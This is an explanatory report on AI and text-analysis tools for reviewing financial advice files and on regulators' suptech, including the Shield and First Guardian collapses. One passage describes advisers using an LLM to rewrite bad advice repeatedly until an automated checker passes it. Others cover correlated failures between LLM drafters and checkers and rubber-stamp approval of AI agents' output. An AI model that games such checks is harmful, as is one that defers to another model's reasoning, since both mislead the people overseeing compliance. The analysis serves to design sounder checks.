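A model's general score is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular compliance task. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 model configurations on 11 tasks from Chinese financial risk and compliance reviews, such as extracting information, choosing the applicable provision and classifying risk. The rankings for different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The model with the best financial and regulatory knowledge could score up to 18 points lower on a particular task than the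 best model for that task.

Zhong and colleagues also used records of 104 real reviews to test whether models ask for more evidence when they should. They took 680 points at which the reviewer had either asked for something or moved on. The reviewer had asked at 583 of them, so a model that always asked would match the reviewer 86% of the time without using any details of the cases. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the model asked for something that was missing, and found that models that asked more often weren't necessarily better at this. The same problem applies to advice files, because a reviewer can nearly always justify asking for more information, even though the request is often useless.

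### A thousand files

Even a fairly accurate tool raises many false alarms when serious problems are uncommon. Suppose a licensee has 1,000 files and 100 of them are seriously deficient, which is about the share that raised significant concerns in REP 562. If the tool catches 90% of the deficient files and wrongly flags 10% of the others, half of the 180 files it flags are false alarms.

It flags 90 deficient files and 90 sound ones, so half of its 180 warnings are right. It misses 10 deficient files.

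Without such a tool, firms usually review a small sample, typically less than 5% of their SoAs according to Kang and colleagues. A random 5% sample of these files would contain 50 files, of which about five would be deficient. The tool finds 18 times as many, but someone has to read 180 files instead of 50. At 2 to 6 hours each, that takes 360 to 1,080 hours, compared with 100 to 300. If the licensee has time to read only 50 files, 50 picked at random from the flagged ones would include about 25 that are deficient, about five times as many as in the random sample of all files.

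The share of warnings that are right depends heavily on how common the problem is:

precision = (deficient files × recall) ÷ (deficient files × recall + sound files × false alarm rate)

| Deficient files in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| 750 | 675 | 75 | 25 | 96% |

The tool is the same in each row. The last row uses the 75% failure rate from REP 562, so a developer who tested the tool on files like those could truthfully advertise 96% precision. But a careful licensee with few bad files would find that five in six of the tool's warnings were wrong.

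A false alarm rate of 10% may also be optimistic. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of whether LLMs can find errors in financial statements, Qwen 3 235B caught 93.5% of the errors in one set of statements but also flagged 74.4% of the clean ones. At those rates, the licensee's tool would flag about 763 of the 1,000 files, and only 12% of its warnings would be right, which is little better than picking files at random. A rule-based program in the same test raised no false alarms but caught only 51.6% of the errors, while Claude Sonnet 4 caught every error and raised no false alarms. So a low false alarm rate is possible, at least where arithmetic is enough to check the answer, but models with similar recall can have very different false alarm rates.

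Misses are harder to count than false alarms. In the original example, a reviewer who opens the 180 flagged files will soon find which warnings were wrong. The 10 missed files are among the other 820. If the licensee reads 50 of those at random, it will more likely than not find none of the 10, and may conclude that the tool misses nothing.

All of these figures also assume that reviewers recognise a deficient file when they read it. A tool that only selects files is of little use if reviewers then pass the deficient ones. The licensees' auditors in REP 515 recorded non-compliance in only about 15% of the files that ASIC failed. At that rate, auditors would record a problem in perhaps 13 of the 90 deficient files the tool sent them, and probably in one or none of the files in the random sample. Serious deficiencies may be easier to spot than ordinary ones, and a warning that quotes the evidence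 would help reviewers find them.

### When the experts disagree

Every accuracy score in this field measures a tool's agreement with a human reviewer. Even an ideal tool can't score 100% if the reviewer is sometimes wrong or the question has no settled answer.

Suppose each file has a correct answer and each reviewer independently gets 10% of files wrong. A perfect tool would agree with a reviewer 90% of the time, and two reviewers would agree with each other 82% of the time (both right in 81% of files and both wrong in 1%). A tool that agreed with one reviewer 82% of the time would therefore be as good as a second reviewer. The same score would be poor on a question where reviewers almost never differ. Kang and colleagues don't report how often their experts agreed, so it is hard to say how much of the 30% error rate on the client's interests was due to mistakes by the program. They mention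 that SRAuditor found evidence the experts had overlooked in some SoAs, but don't say how many.

Reviewers tend to disagree most on the questions that matter most. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), two LLM judges and a human read the same 100 exchanges between customers and a banking agent. They agreed well on whether the agent had overstated or understated what it had done, with kappas of 0.75 to 0.92. They agreed barely better than chance, at best, on whether a statement was misleading (the highest kappa was 0.09), and the researchers dropped that category. Nine of the human's verdicts also needed correcting, because the first coding sheet had left out an identity check that the bank had already run.

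Some disagreement is only a difference in strictness. In *AIReg-Bench*, the experts' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651 (another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement), which Marino and colleagues call moderate. One of the six experts scored well below the others on average, and another scored well above. Without those two, alpha rose to 0.786. A firm can deal with such differences by agreeing on conventions and training its reviewers.

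Taking the median of experts' scores doesn't resolve every disagreement. Three experts scored one excerpt about credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would get full marks, while a model that answered 1 would make the largest possible error even though a qualified expert gave the same score. In the IBM pilot on financial advice, reviewers who accepted a client's wish for an SMSF were applying a different test from those who questioned it. Averaging their verdicts would produce a number that reflects neither test. Sherchan and colleagues concluded that AI could not handle such subjective judgements accurately enough for a government agency.

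Researchers often create the right answers themselves, either by planting violations or by having software generate the labels. In *Between the Lines*, Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) say that whether a conversation amounts to investment advice is "inherently subjective", and that labelling examples often takes legal expertise. They had one LLM supply the reference labels and then tested others against them. This makes a large test affordable, but a high score may only mean that two models give the same labels, whether or not those labels are correct.

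The choice of expert can even reverse a result. If a developer had used the verdicts of the licensees' auditors in REP 515 as the standard, a program that agreed with ASIC on every file would have scored 30% for accuracy, and one that copied the auditors' mistakes would have scored 100%. A licensee that trains or tests a tool on its own past reviews takes the same risk. It would learn more by having two independent reviewers read each test file, reporting how often they agree with each other and with the tool, and examining separately the files they disagree on.

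## What can a check of the documents miss?

Two independent reviewers can read the same client file, agree that it complies, and both be wrong because the adviser left something out. Even when the advice does comply, the client may lose money. A program that reviews the file can judge only what is in it, which is an imperfect guide to the advice and a worse guide to what happens to the client.

### Documents, advice and results

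A well-written SoA can contain bad advice. For example, a program can confirm that an adviser has declared no financial interest in the recommended product, but it can't check from the SoA whether the declaration is true.

Good advice can also be poorly documented. Joel Ronchi, then chief executive of the compliance company Fourth Line, said in Professional Planner's *Show me the evidence* (2023) that flags in the company's reports came from missing evidence or a weak connection between the SoA and the supporting documents, and that "It's not negligence." Fourth Line sells its reviews to the industry, so it has a reason to be polite about advisers, but ASIC's reviewers also failed files that didn't demonstrate compliance.

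A bad result also doesn't prove that the advice was bad. In August 2026, a disciplinary panel considered two cases in which a client followed advice and exceeded the transfer balance cap, which limits how much superannuation a person can move into a tax-free pension. ASIC reported that the panel took no action in either case. Exceeding the cap wasn't enough to justify discipline in these cases, though the advice may still have been poor.

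Clients sometimes escape the consequences of bad advice. ASIC's *Statement of Claim* (2026) against the licensee Interprac lists 26 sample clients whose advisers allegedly broke the best interests duty by recommending two risky funds, Shield and First Guardian. Five of these clients never had money placed in either fund, so they avoided the later losses.

### Shield and First Guardian

More than 11,000 people invested over A$1 billion in two funds, Shield and First Guardian, according to *Toward a safer financial system for Australians* (Kirkland, 2026). Telemarketers and websites often found the clients and passed them to advisers, who recommended that they move their superannuation to a new platform and invest much of it in one or both funds. Both funds have since failed. Shield's receivers estimated in late 2024 that investors might recover 22% to 58% of their money. First Guardian's liquidators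 think that eight investments the fund had valued at about A$59 million may fetch about A$505,000.

Clients with almost identical SoAs could end up with very different losses, depending on their superannuation trustee. By February 2026, two of the four trustees involved, Macquarie and Netwealth, had returned A$422 million to about 4,000 members, Kirkland said. ASIC was still seeking compensation from the other two.

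In 2026, ASIC announced bans of five or six years for three former advisers at the licensee MWL Financial Services. It found that their SoAs contained false and misleading statements about Shield's past performance. Shield had only started in May 2021.

The Interprac case is the most informative about file reviews, because ASIC describes what the licensee's reviewers looked at and missed. ASIC alleges that 6,843 clients invested about A$677 million in the funds on the advice of two firms operating under Interprac's licence, Venture Egg and Rhys Reilly's firm. Interprac said it would defend itself "vigorously", according to Professional Planner's *InterPrac denies wrongdoing as ASIC sues over Shield, First Guardian involvement* (2025). Ferras Merhi, who ran Venture Egg, also disputes any wrongdoing, according to Professional Planner's *InterPrac delays paying out Shield, First Guardian investors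 amid AFCA dispute* (2026). The Federal Court of Australia was still setting deadlines for evidence in its *Order* (2026) of 16 July, so the details below are ASIC's account only.

| Alleged problem | What a checker needed to find it |
|---|---|
| Projections that assumed growth of 14.18% a year | The SoA |
| Higher fees after a promise of lower ones | The SoA, if it gave both fees |
| Another person's name in a client's SoA | The SoA |
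| A client's whole superannuation in a fund "not intended as a complete investment program" | The SoA and the fund's disclosure statement |
| A performance history from before the fund existed | The SoA and the fund's start date |
| Advice to buy Shield after the licensee had told advisers to stop | The SoA and the licensee's list of suspended funds |
| The same goals for different clients | Several SoAs |
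| Payments to the adviser's company from the fund's associates | Payment records |

### What the text alone could show

Interprac's reviewers found several of these problems just by reading statements of advice, and a program could have found them too. For example, a rule that flags any assumed return above a set limit would catch the assumption of 14.18% a year. At that rate, A$100,000 grows to about A$377,000 in ten years, compared with A$197,000 at 7%.

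IBM's six indicators might have done worse. The insurance indicator would have flagged the SoAs that ignored insurance. But the indicator for the client's later position checked for a ten-year projection with a good result, so an inflated projection could have satisfied it. The diversification indicator counted asset classes rather than funds, so an SoA that put everything into Shield could have passed because Shield held several asset classes.

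The goals indicator has a similar weakness. An adviser who records the same goals for every client can write one recommendation that matches them perfectly. Each SoA would look fine on its own, and the least personal advice would match its stated goals most closely.

### What needed other records

Some of the missing information was in Shield's product disclosure statement, which warned that the fund wasn't meant to be a complete investment program. Half of the ten files Interprac reviewed in May 2023 recommended putting all of the client's superannuation into Shield. An LLM given the disclosure statement and a client's file could have placed the warning beside the recommendation. According to ASIC, Interprac's audits didn't involve reading disclosure statements or considering whether the products were appropriate.

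The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which settles disputes between clients and financial firms, found other warning signs in the same place. In a case against MWL, it said the adviser had failed to consider unclear fees and the possible use of debt within the fund, Professional Planner reported.

A fund's name also doesn't always show what the fund holds. One client's SoA recommended that she put about A$242,000 into the "5 Point High Growth Fund", which had 60% of its holdings in Shield and First Guardian, according to ifa's *AFCA publishes lead decisions in Shield, First Guardian complaints*. That 60% would be about A$145,000 of her savings. A program that searched for the two troubled funds by name could have missed this exposure without a list of the 5 Point fund's holdings.

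Other signs appear only when someone compares clients. In February 2023, Interprac's reviewers noticed that the objectives in all five files they read were identical. Shared wording isn't suspicious by itself, because advisers use templates and many people want a comfortable retirement. A program should ignore the standard disclosures, compare the goals and reasons, and check whether the recommendation changes when the client's circumstances do. Of ASIC's 26 sample clients, 18 were told to put at least 80% of their superannuation into one of the two funds, although their balances ranged from about A$44,000 to A$601,000. ASIC chose these clients to support its case, so the proportion may be different among the other clients.

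Some warning signs were visible without reading any advice. Venture Egg's monthly revenue rose from about A$409,000 in February 2023 to A$1.72 million in April, and Interprac noticed the increase.

The alleged payments to Merhi's company were the hardest to detect from the files. ASIC's *Concise Statement* (2025) against Merhi alleges that his Statements of Advice (SoAs) said he had no vested interest in the products, while his company received more than A$19 million from entities associated with First Guardian. It also alleges that SoAs falsely described the funds as operated by Macquarie. A program could check who ran a fund against a public register, but it would need bank records or an honest disclosure to find the payments.

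Outside records can also be wrong. ASIC alleges that Shield's disclosure statements didn't reveal its large holdings of unlisted property until July 2023. In a separate case, ASIC (2026) alleges that First Guardian's auditors issued false or misleading clean reports for the 2020 to 2024 financial years. *First Guardian bosses sued as collapse adds to CSLR bill* (Sellers, 2026) reports ASIC's further allegation that at least A$57 million went to entities linked to First Guardian's former directors, which no review of advice files would have found.

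Missing records matter in ordinary cases too. ASIC reported a case from August 2023 in which an adviser recommended that two clients move their superannuation without noticing that their old funds included death and disability insurance. The clients lost the cover. The adviser wrote two further advice documents without spotting the mistake, which was discovered a year later. A program given only those documents would have had no evidence of the insurance, but statements from the old funds would have shown it.

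### The warnings that changed nothing

Until April 2025, Interprac subscribed to Fourth Line, which produced automated reports on problems in advice documents. In a review in September and October 2023, five Venture Egg statements of advice scored an average of 42%. Interprac called this low in its report and noted that Venture Egg's scores had been consistently poor. ASIC alleges that Interprac imposed no meaningful consequences.

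The low scores count in the software's favour, although ASIC doesn't say which faults produced them. They may have reflected only missing warnings and poor projections, not any assessment of the funds. In a report dated 5 September, Interprac's staff had judged five files from Reilly's firm "of good quality" overall, though two of the files recommended putting the client's entire superannuation into Shield.

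Interprac had also tried checking the advice before clients received it. From 27 July 2022, Venture Egg was supposed to submit every file for approval. By 5 September it had submitted three SoAs, while its advisers had recommended Shield to 75 clients, according to ASIC's *Concise Statement* (2025) against Interprac. At other times, advisers chose which files Interprac would audit. Better text analysis can't find problems in files that nobody submits, so a licensee needs to compare the number of files it checks with the number of clients who invest.

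### Giving advisers and auditors the same tool

Sherchan and colleagues proposed a single application with separate views for advisers and auditors. Advisers would check an SoA against the risk indicators before giving it to the client, and auditors could later see the same ratings and any comments the adviser added.

The main advantage is timing. Dew (2022) reports in *The importance of pre-vetting SOAs* that Fourth Line made a similar argument for checking advice in advance, since the adviser may already have broken the law once the client has the SoA. In the case of the lost insurance, a prompt to confirm what cover the old fund provided might have spared the clients a year without it.

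Clients can also benefit when advisers write what the tool accepts. If an adviser states the cost of switching funds only because the tool requires it, the client still learns the cost.

An automated check can miss bad advice when it looks for signs of good advice that are easy to add without improving the advice itself. Under the IBM pilot's ratings, an adviser could have turned a high risk into a low one without changing the recommendation, by acknowledging that the client's cash flow would fall and adding that the client would still reach their goals.

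People already adjust records to suit human checkers. In February 2021, Merhi sent Interprac a draft SoA that put everything into First Guardian. According to ASIC, a compliance manager replied that it shouldn't sound so templated that it "stretches plausibility that everyone could have wanted the same thing". Later that year, a compliance manager listened to calls and raised concerns that callers were promoting First Guardian and departing from their script. About a month later, in July, Interprac approved a telemarketer's call script and praised it for not mentioning a product.

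Checks on fees have produced similar behaviour. In June 2026, ASIC announced a ten-year ban for an adviser who had relied on service agreements with signatures the clients hadn't provided. ASIC found that the adviser had also created inaccurate file notes, or had someone else create them, to justify charging ongoing fees.

Software makes this kind of trial and error easier. Suppose a tool wrongly passes 10% of deficient SoAs, and an adviser rewrites the same bad advice until a version passes. If each version had an independent 10% chance, the adviser would succeed within five attempts 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Versions of the same advice wouldn't be independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but an LLM can produce many more than five versions.

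In IBM's design, the application records the changes that users make to goals and recommendations, which is part of the solution. If it also kept every draft, an auditor could look at SoAs that went from red to green and see whether the adviser had changed the advice or only the wording. Regulators could also keep some tests private, such as one that looks for identical goals across hundreds of clients. There is little reason to hide a test for a missing warning, because the adviser should be able to fix that.

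### When AI also writes the advice

FST Media reports that many advisers use AI to take minutes, fill in fact-finds and write file notes. It also quotes Matt Esler, chief executive of the advice software developer Padua, as predicting that ASIC will use AI to check such documents. This is a vendor's forecast and doesn't show that ASIC has such a system.

Agreement between documents proves less if AI writes the notes. Suppose the note-taking software leaves out the back operation that Dana, the invented client, had. An LLM may then draft an SoA from the notes without mentioning the operation, and another LLM that compares the two documents will find no contradiction. A human can leave the operation out of the notes too, but an adviser who was at the meeting may remember it when reading the draft. To find the omission, a checker would need the recording or Dana's medical information.

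The drafter and the checker may also misunderstand the same rule. Suppose an LLM drafts 1,000 SoAs and makes a serious mistake in 100 of them, and the checker misses 10% of serious mistakes. If the two fail independently, 10 bad SoAs get through. If half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding the checker shares, and it misses all of those, at least 50 get through. Testing the checker on human-written SoAs might not reveal this.

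The two 2026 experiments gave mixed results on using a second LLM to check the work of a first. In Luo and colleagues' test, Claude Fable became more lenient after reading another LLM's reasons, but in Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 caught most of the insurance violations that another LLM had missed. Neither experiment used advice files.

A sensible firm would therefore use one model to draft the advice and a different one to check it, and have the checker assess the client's facts before it reads the drafter's justification. Ordinary code can recalculate the figures. These steps don't help if both models start from the same incomplete notes.

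### Trusting the rating too much

The Interprac case is also an example of people relying on a rating, although it came from a research company, not AI. Interprac automatically approved managed funds that received at least 3.5 stars from SQM Research. First Guardian got exactly 3.5, one level above "caution required". SQM's reports noted the fund's short record, its heavy exposure to property development and lending, and its links to related parties. ASIC alleges that Interprac relied on SQM's reports and made no assessment of its own.

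According to the claim, nobody at Interprac read either fund's disclosure statements until July 2023, after ASIC wrote to the company. Garry Crole, the chief executive, then read them within about two days. Minutes of a meeting on 7 July record Crole calling the funds "heavily conflicted" and their charges "awful". Reading the statements had apparently been enough to find problems that the star rating had not shown for more than two years.

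A green light on an SoA could have the same effect. Suppose a tool catches 80% of deficient files and a reviewer working alone catches 60%. If their errors are independent, together they catch 92%, because only 8% of deficient files get past both (0.2 × 0.4). If the reviewer just accepts the tool's rating, together they catch 80%, the same as the tool alone.

Firms can measure how much the rating influences reviewers. They can ask reviewers to record a verdict on some files before seeing the rating, or include files that have known faults but a green rating and see who objects. In REP 515, licensees' auditors missed fewer problems when ASIC had ordered the audit, so reviewers may well read more carefully if they know some green files are tests.

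A reviewer may also have a conflict of interest. ASIC alleges that from January 2023, Interprac's head of advice and compliance had a consulting agreement with one of Merhi's companies, for 16 hours a week at A$5,500 a month. Such an agreement would give a reviewer a reason to accept a green rating or overlook a red one.

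## How do supervisors use text analysis on firms today?

Regulators have less reason than a licensee's own reviewer to overlook a bad file, but they oversee many firms and can't read most of what those firms write. Several therefore use text analysis to decide what their staff should read first. The best-documented systems process company filings, board papers, contracts and advertisements, but not the advice that clients receive.

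### ASIC after the symposia

ASIC planned more public trials for 2019–20 but suspended several when the COVID-19 pandemic put firms under strain. It tried suptech on its own work instead. In REP 685, ASIC (2021) describes five projects.

| Project | Material | What ASIC reported |
|---|---|---|
| Financial promotions | Web pages and Google advertisements | 1,950 possible problems in almost 1.7 million pages, and over 100 in 1,000 advertisements |
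| Prospectuses | Companies' fundraising documents, about 800 a year | Faster reviews and better risk ratings, but mixed performance overall |
| Evidence scoring | Documents collected in investigations | Potential to make searches more efficient; not yet finished |
| Voice analytics | Three existing sets of recordings | A framework for future projects, and more audio reviewed more accurately |
| Data automation | Licensing information and reports of misconduct | Quicker and more accurate internal reports, but problems with existing software |

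ASIC's promotions trial ran from June to August 2020, using software from a regtech firm called Red Marker. The software flagged 1,950 of 1.7 million web pages, or about one in 870, which was few enough for ASIC's staff to review. ASIC doesn't say how many of the flagged pages broke a rule, so the software's precision is unknown. Its recall is also unknown, because nobody read the other pages.

The prospectus project most resembled a file review. Prospectuses are long and ASIC's staff reviewed them by hand, so the program was meant to sort them by risk before anyone investigated further. ASIC compared the program's results with manual reviews but published no figures. It said performance was mixed because the sorting involved complex concepts, but also that risk ratings became more accurate. Both could be true if the program recognised some risky features well and others badly.

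For the evidence project, consultants combined ASIC's document system with data from past enforcement cases to help investigators decide which documents to read first, and tried the combined system on live investigations. An investigation into an adviser might well include client files, but ASIC doesn't mention client files.

ASIC also went ahead with one public trial, in August 2020, using loan files. It made up 20 files and planted faults in each, such as missing documents or facts that differed between documents. Three firms demonstrated their software, including Advice RegTech, which had taken part in the advice symposium. Each file came with six months of bank transactions, so a program could compare the borrower's stated spending with their actual spending. The invented advice files had no such outside record. ASIC again found that 20 files were too few to train a model and that complicated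 cases might still need a person.

In January 2021, ASIC expected it might soon put some of its suptech trials into regular use. It hasn't made clear which ones it did. ASIC's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, last updated in February 2026, describes its uses of AI only by type, including extracting information from text, finding signs of fraud and other risks, and making recommendations to human decision-makers. ASIC's register of individual uses is internal. Under ASIC's policy, people review or oversee the output before the agency acts.

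ASIC doesn't mention AI reading advice files in either document. This doesn't settle whether it uses AI this way, because ASIC warns that it may not disclose some uses of AI in surveillance and enforcement. Secrecy would make any such tool's tests harder to game, but it would also keep outsiders from knowing how accurate the tool is.

### Sleuth, the FCA's document platform

When the FCA examines a firm, it may receive many board minutes, internal audit reports and management papers. Its supervisors increasingly asked its data specialists for help with these documents, so the specialists built an NLP platform called Sleuth, according to the World Bank's *The Next Wave of Suptech Innovation* (2021). A supervisor uploads a set of documents and runs standard analyses to find common themes and see where to look in each document.

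The World Bank compares tools of this kind to a powerful version of the "find" command. They usually rely on two methods. A "bag of words" search shows where and how often chosen words and phrases occur. A topic model finds words that tend to occur together, so it can reveal themes the supervisor didn't think to search for. For one task, the FCA took its search terms directly from European Union law, including the data protection regulation. Choosing good terms takes some knowledge of both the law and the firm.

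Neither the World Bank nor the FCA has explained how the platform decides which documents come first. A simple method would be to count the search terms per 1,000 words. Suppose a supervisor is looking for problems with pension transfers. A 2,000-word audit report that mentions them 12 times would score 6, and a 20,000-word board pack that mentions them 30 times would score 1.5. The supervisor would start with the audit report, even if the firm admitted only in the board pack that it had stopped checking transfers. This matters less if the supervisor eventually reads both, but a supervisor who only has time for the top of the list could miss the admission.

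In May 2023, in reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA said that "a small number of users" across the organisation had an NLP platform for deciding which sets of documents to review first. It didn't name the platform, but the description fits Sleuth, which was used on documents from inside firms. The FCA had also tried searching documents by meaning, detecting images inside them, and using machine learning to prioritise work, but these were still small experiments.

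The Bank of England, which supervises banks and insurers, had got further with a similar tool. By 2021, about 400 of its supervisors were using it to compare documents from different firms, according to the World Bank. Building a proof of concept took four to six months, and choosing and contracting a supplier took another year. Testing was difficult partly because the law limited what the Bank could share with outside companies.

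The FCA also uses text analysis during investigations. In *Financial conduct authority's approach towards supervision and enforcement*, Ruhela (2026) describes investigators using NLP to search emails and other records and work out who knew what and when. A committee of people still decides whether to take action.

### The FCA's plans for AI agents

The FCA's ambitions have grown a lot since 2023. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, then a senior FCA official, to review how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends that the FCA build an "Agentic Supervisory Model", a set of AI tools that would help staff find patterns of harm across many firms. A single firm can't see such patterns, and a supervisor who reads one firm's papers at a time may miss them too. In the Shield and First Guardian cases, for example, several firms' advice involved the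 same two funds.

AI agents could sort through the documents that firms submit, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. The law firm also reports that Mills sets out five levels of freedom for these agents and recommends that the FCA use the third and fourth, "consultant" and "approver", but not the fifth, "observer".

Suppose the FCA is worried about pension transfers. At the consultant level, an AI system might compare ten firms and recommend which one to visit, but a supervisor would decide. At the approver level, it might also draft a letter asking that firm for its files, and a supervisor would approve the letter before it went out. At the observer level, the system would send the letter itself while the supervisor monitored the results.

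The approver level is safe only if the supervisor actually considers each letter. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) explains that Mills raises this problem for firms: human review works only if reviewers have the right information and can question the AI's output. An official with 50 drafts to approve in a morning may do little to get that information or question the drafts.

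Mills left the decision to the FCA's board and executives, who seem to like the idea. When the review came out, the FCA's chair said the regulator was already using AI to be "more efficient and effective". In October 2026, the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", automating more of its supervision and stepping in sooner when it finds problems, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

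The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, outlined in a draft speech that month how AI agents could review cases, bring together firms' returns and other intelligence, and point out gaps to staff, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). The draft has no timetable, and Rathi's main concerns were trading, market abuse and financial crime. An agent that reviews cases could presumably review suitability reports too, but the FCA hasn't said it will use one for that.

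### The SEC's model of investment advisers

By 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was using a machine learning model to examine investment advisory firms. The model analyzed the firms' regulatory filings, not the advice they gave clients. Scott Bauguess, then acting director of the SEC's economics division, described it in a speech.

The SEC started with simple word counts. In one early test, staff counted how often companies mentioned credit default swaps, a type of contract that played a part in the 2008 financial crisis. *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017) reports that three banks mentioned them in 1998 and more than 100 companies had by 2004. But the big increase came in 2009, after the crisis had struck, and an earlier increase would have helped only if someone had known to count those words.

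This led the SEC to topic models, which don't need a list of words to search for. In one study, its researchers found that companies facing enforcement action over their financial reports had written less than usual about their performance. A keyword search would have had trouble finding this because the warning sign was what the companies left out.

The model for advisers worked in two stages:

1. Topic modelling identified the themes in each firm's filings, and a separate count of negative financial words measured their tone. Together these picked out firms whose filings were unusual.
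2. A second algorithm combined those results with the outcomes of past SEC examinations, and predicted how risky each firm was.

The second stage matters because a filing may cover an odd subject simply because the firm has an unusual business. The algorithm used past examinations to estimate which oddities had accompanied misconduct.

When the SEC tested the model on past data, it was five times better than chance at finding language that could justify a referral to the agency's enforcement staff. Bauguess didn't say how common such language was, so the figure is hard to interpret. If 2% of filings contained it, 100 filings chosen by the model would include about 10 with such language, compared with about 2 in a random 100. That would greatly help the SEC choose whom to examine, but about 90 of the 100 filings would be false alarms. Bauguess acknowledged the model raised false alarms and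 said experts checked its output.

A model can beat random selection by that much only when problems are fairly rare. Where 75% of files fail, as in REP 562, even a perfect model would find only a third more failing files than random selection would.

Bauguess pointed out that nobody knows about a fraud until someone finds it, so a model trained on past examinations learns only from the misconduct that examiners caught. If they rarely looked at a certain kind of firm, the model has few examples of what goes wrong there. Examiners who follow its predictions may then keep returning to the same kinds of firms and finding the same problems. Ruhela similarly worries that a model trained on the FCA's past enforcement could single out smaller firms because they had received more scrutiny. Examining some firms at random would give the model examples that its predictions didn't select.

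By 2017, the predictions were an "increasingly important factor" in choosing which firms to examine, so the SEC was using them routinely. People still did the examinations, and Bauguess said that a prediction should never be the only basis for enforcement. He expected later systems to write reports on possible violations and pass them to staff. His speech is good evidence of what the SEC did in 2017, but its current models may be quite different.

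### Results from the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland

The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) used software to check the documents that new investment funds submit when they register. The software replaced manual checks with more than 16 rules, which AFM staff could view and change. It either approved a registration or recommended further checks. According to the World Bank, the AFM estimated that this cut the time its supervisors spent by 25% to 50%.

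Even a 50% time saving only doubles the speed of the work, far less than the speed-up IBM's figures suggested for advice files. But the AFM's estimate covers the whole process, including the part people still did.

The AFM also used software to check the accounts of listed companies. It received about 350 sets a year and used to review 10% of them. The software checked nearly all of them. It first looked for simple errors, such as assets and liabilities that didn't match, and then estimated the chance that each set was wrong. Supervisors then fully reviewed only the high-risk sets. The companies submitted their accounts in a standard format that labels every figure, so the AFM avoided the trouble that developers had with tables in SoAs.

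Both Dutch systems were in regular use by 2021. A trial at Portugal's central bank, the Banco de Portugal, was closer to checking an SoA, because it compared the wording of documents with legal requirements. Each year the bank receives more than 300 new credit agreement templates and over 1,000 changes to old ones. In 2019, it tested software on 20 types of template and 12 fairly simple rules.

Those 12 rules were only about a fifth of the ones that applied, so the trial left out most of them, including the harder ones. Differences in lenders' wording and layouts also made the checks more difficult, and the World Bank expected the more complex rules to need more time and money. It doesn't report how accurate the software was. Templates should be easier to check than advice, since the same text goes to many customers and the rules don't depend on one person's health or debts.

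Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, is testing a more recent design, a generative AI tool that flags passages worth a closer look in the growing number of documents its staff must read before inspecting a firm (Amstad, 2026, *The Global State of SupTech*). Marlene Amstad, who chairs FINMA, said the tool had learned from a large number of past inspections. One model suggests passages, and a second, independent model checks whether the text supports each suggestion. Supervisors see only the suggestions that pass. The tool was still a proof of concept in June 2026.

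The second model can remove false alarms, but it can't find anything the first one missed. Suppose the documents contain 20 important passages. The first model flags 16 of them, along with 30 that don't matter. The second rejects 25 of those 30, but also one of the important passages. The supervisor gets 20 suggestions instead of 46, and 15 of them are worth reading. Precision has risen from 35% to 75%, while recall has fallen from 80% to 75%. That is probably a good trade if the supervisor will also read some of the other documents, and a worse one if not.

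### How many supervisors use AI?

Recent surveys give very different answers, mainly because they ask about different things.

| Survey | What it measured | Share of authorities |
|---|---|---|
| State of SupTech Report 2025 | Widespread use of generative AI | 2% |
| Cambridge survey, April 2026 | "Advanced" adoption of AI | About 20% |
| Supervision Benchmarks 2026 | Any use of AI in supervision | About 74% |

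The 2% comes from a report by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and a consultancy, cited in S&P Global's *Closing the gap*. The previous year's edition used a much broader measure, counting 171 authorities in 107 countries with some kind of suptech in operation, according to the Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter 16*. Suptech can include tools that don't use AI, such as a web page where firms upload their returns.

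The 20% is from Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). The highest figure is from a survey of only 35 institutions. Nine of them used no AI, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026). A year earlier, only 24% of those surveyed had used any. The increase could partly reflect a change in who answered, but AI tools for office work have also become much easier to get. The most common uses were summarising and preparing documents, according to Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026), and 46% of the institutions used AI to analyse data. A supervisor who asks a chatbot to summarise a board paper would presumably count as a user, although that is very different from using a system that ranks firms by risk.

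IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators such as ASIC and the SEC, surveyed 49 authorities in early 2025 and concluded that suptech "is no longer experimental", according to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026). Amstad, who led the work, said, however, that it was still early days and that the authorities had only partly implemented most of their uses. Just over half of the jurisdictions had a budget for suptech. Efficiency and effectiveness were a high priority for 91% of authorities, compared with 4% for cutting staff.

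Firms are adopting generative AI faster than supervisors. In the State of SupTech figures, 30% of financial institutions had deployed it broadly, compared with 2% of supervisors. A firm is therefore much more likely to use AI to help write its documents than its regulator is to use it to help review them.

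## How do advice firms use the tools, and who answers for mistakes?

An advice firm can run a checking program at three points: before the client receives the advice, afterwards to choose files for a person to review, or years later to find clients it owes compensation. The same program could do all three jobs, but the consequences of its mistakes differ. Wrongly flagging a sound SoA before delivery delays the client's advice, and wrongly picking a sound file for audit wastes a few hours of a reviewer's time. In a search for clients owed compensation, missing one is much worse than flagging one wrongly, because the client may never learn that the firm owes them money.

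### Before the client receives the advice

Keith Cullen, managing director of the Australian licensee WT Financial, told shareholders that staff had reviewed more than 11,000 advice files through an "AI-enabled" system in the past financial year and had made more than 7,000 improvements (Dew, 2025, *‘Not just a compliance tool’*). He called this "real-time peer review", which suggests that files are checked before the advice is delivered, although the reported remarks don't say so outright.

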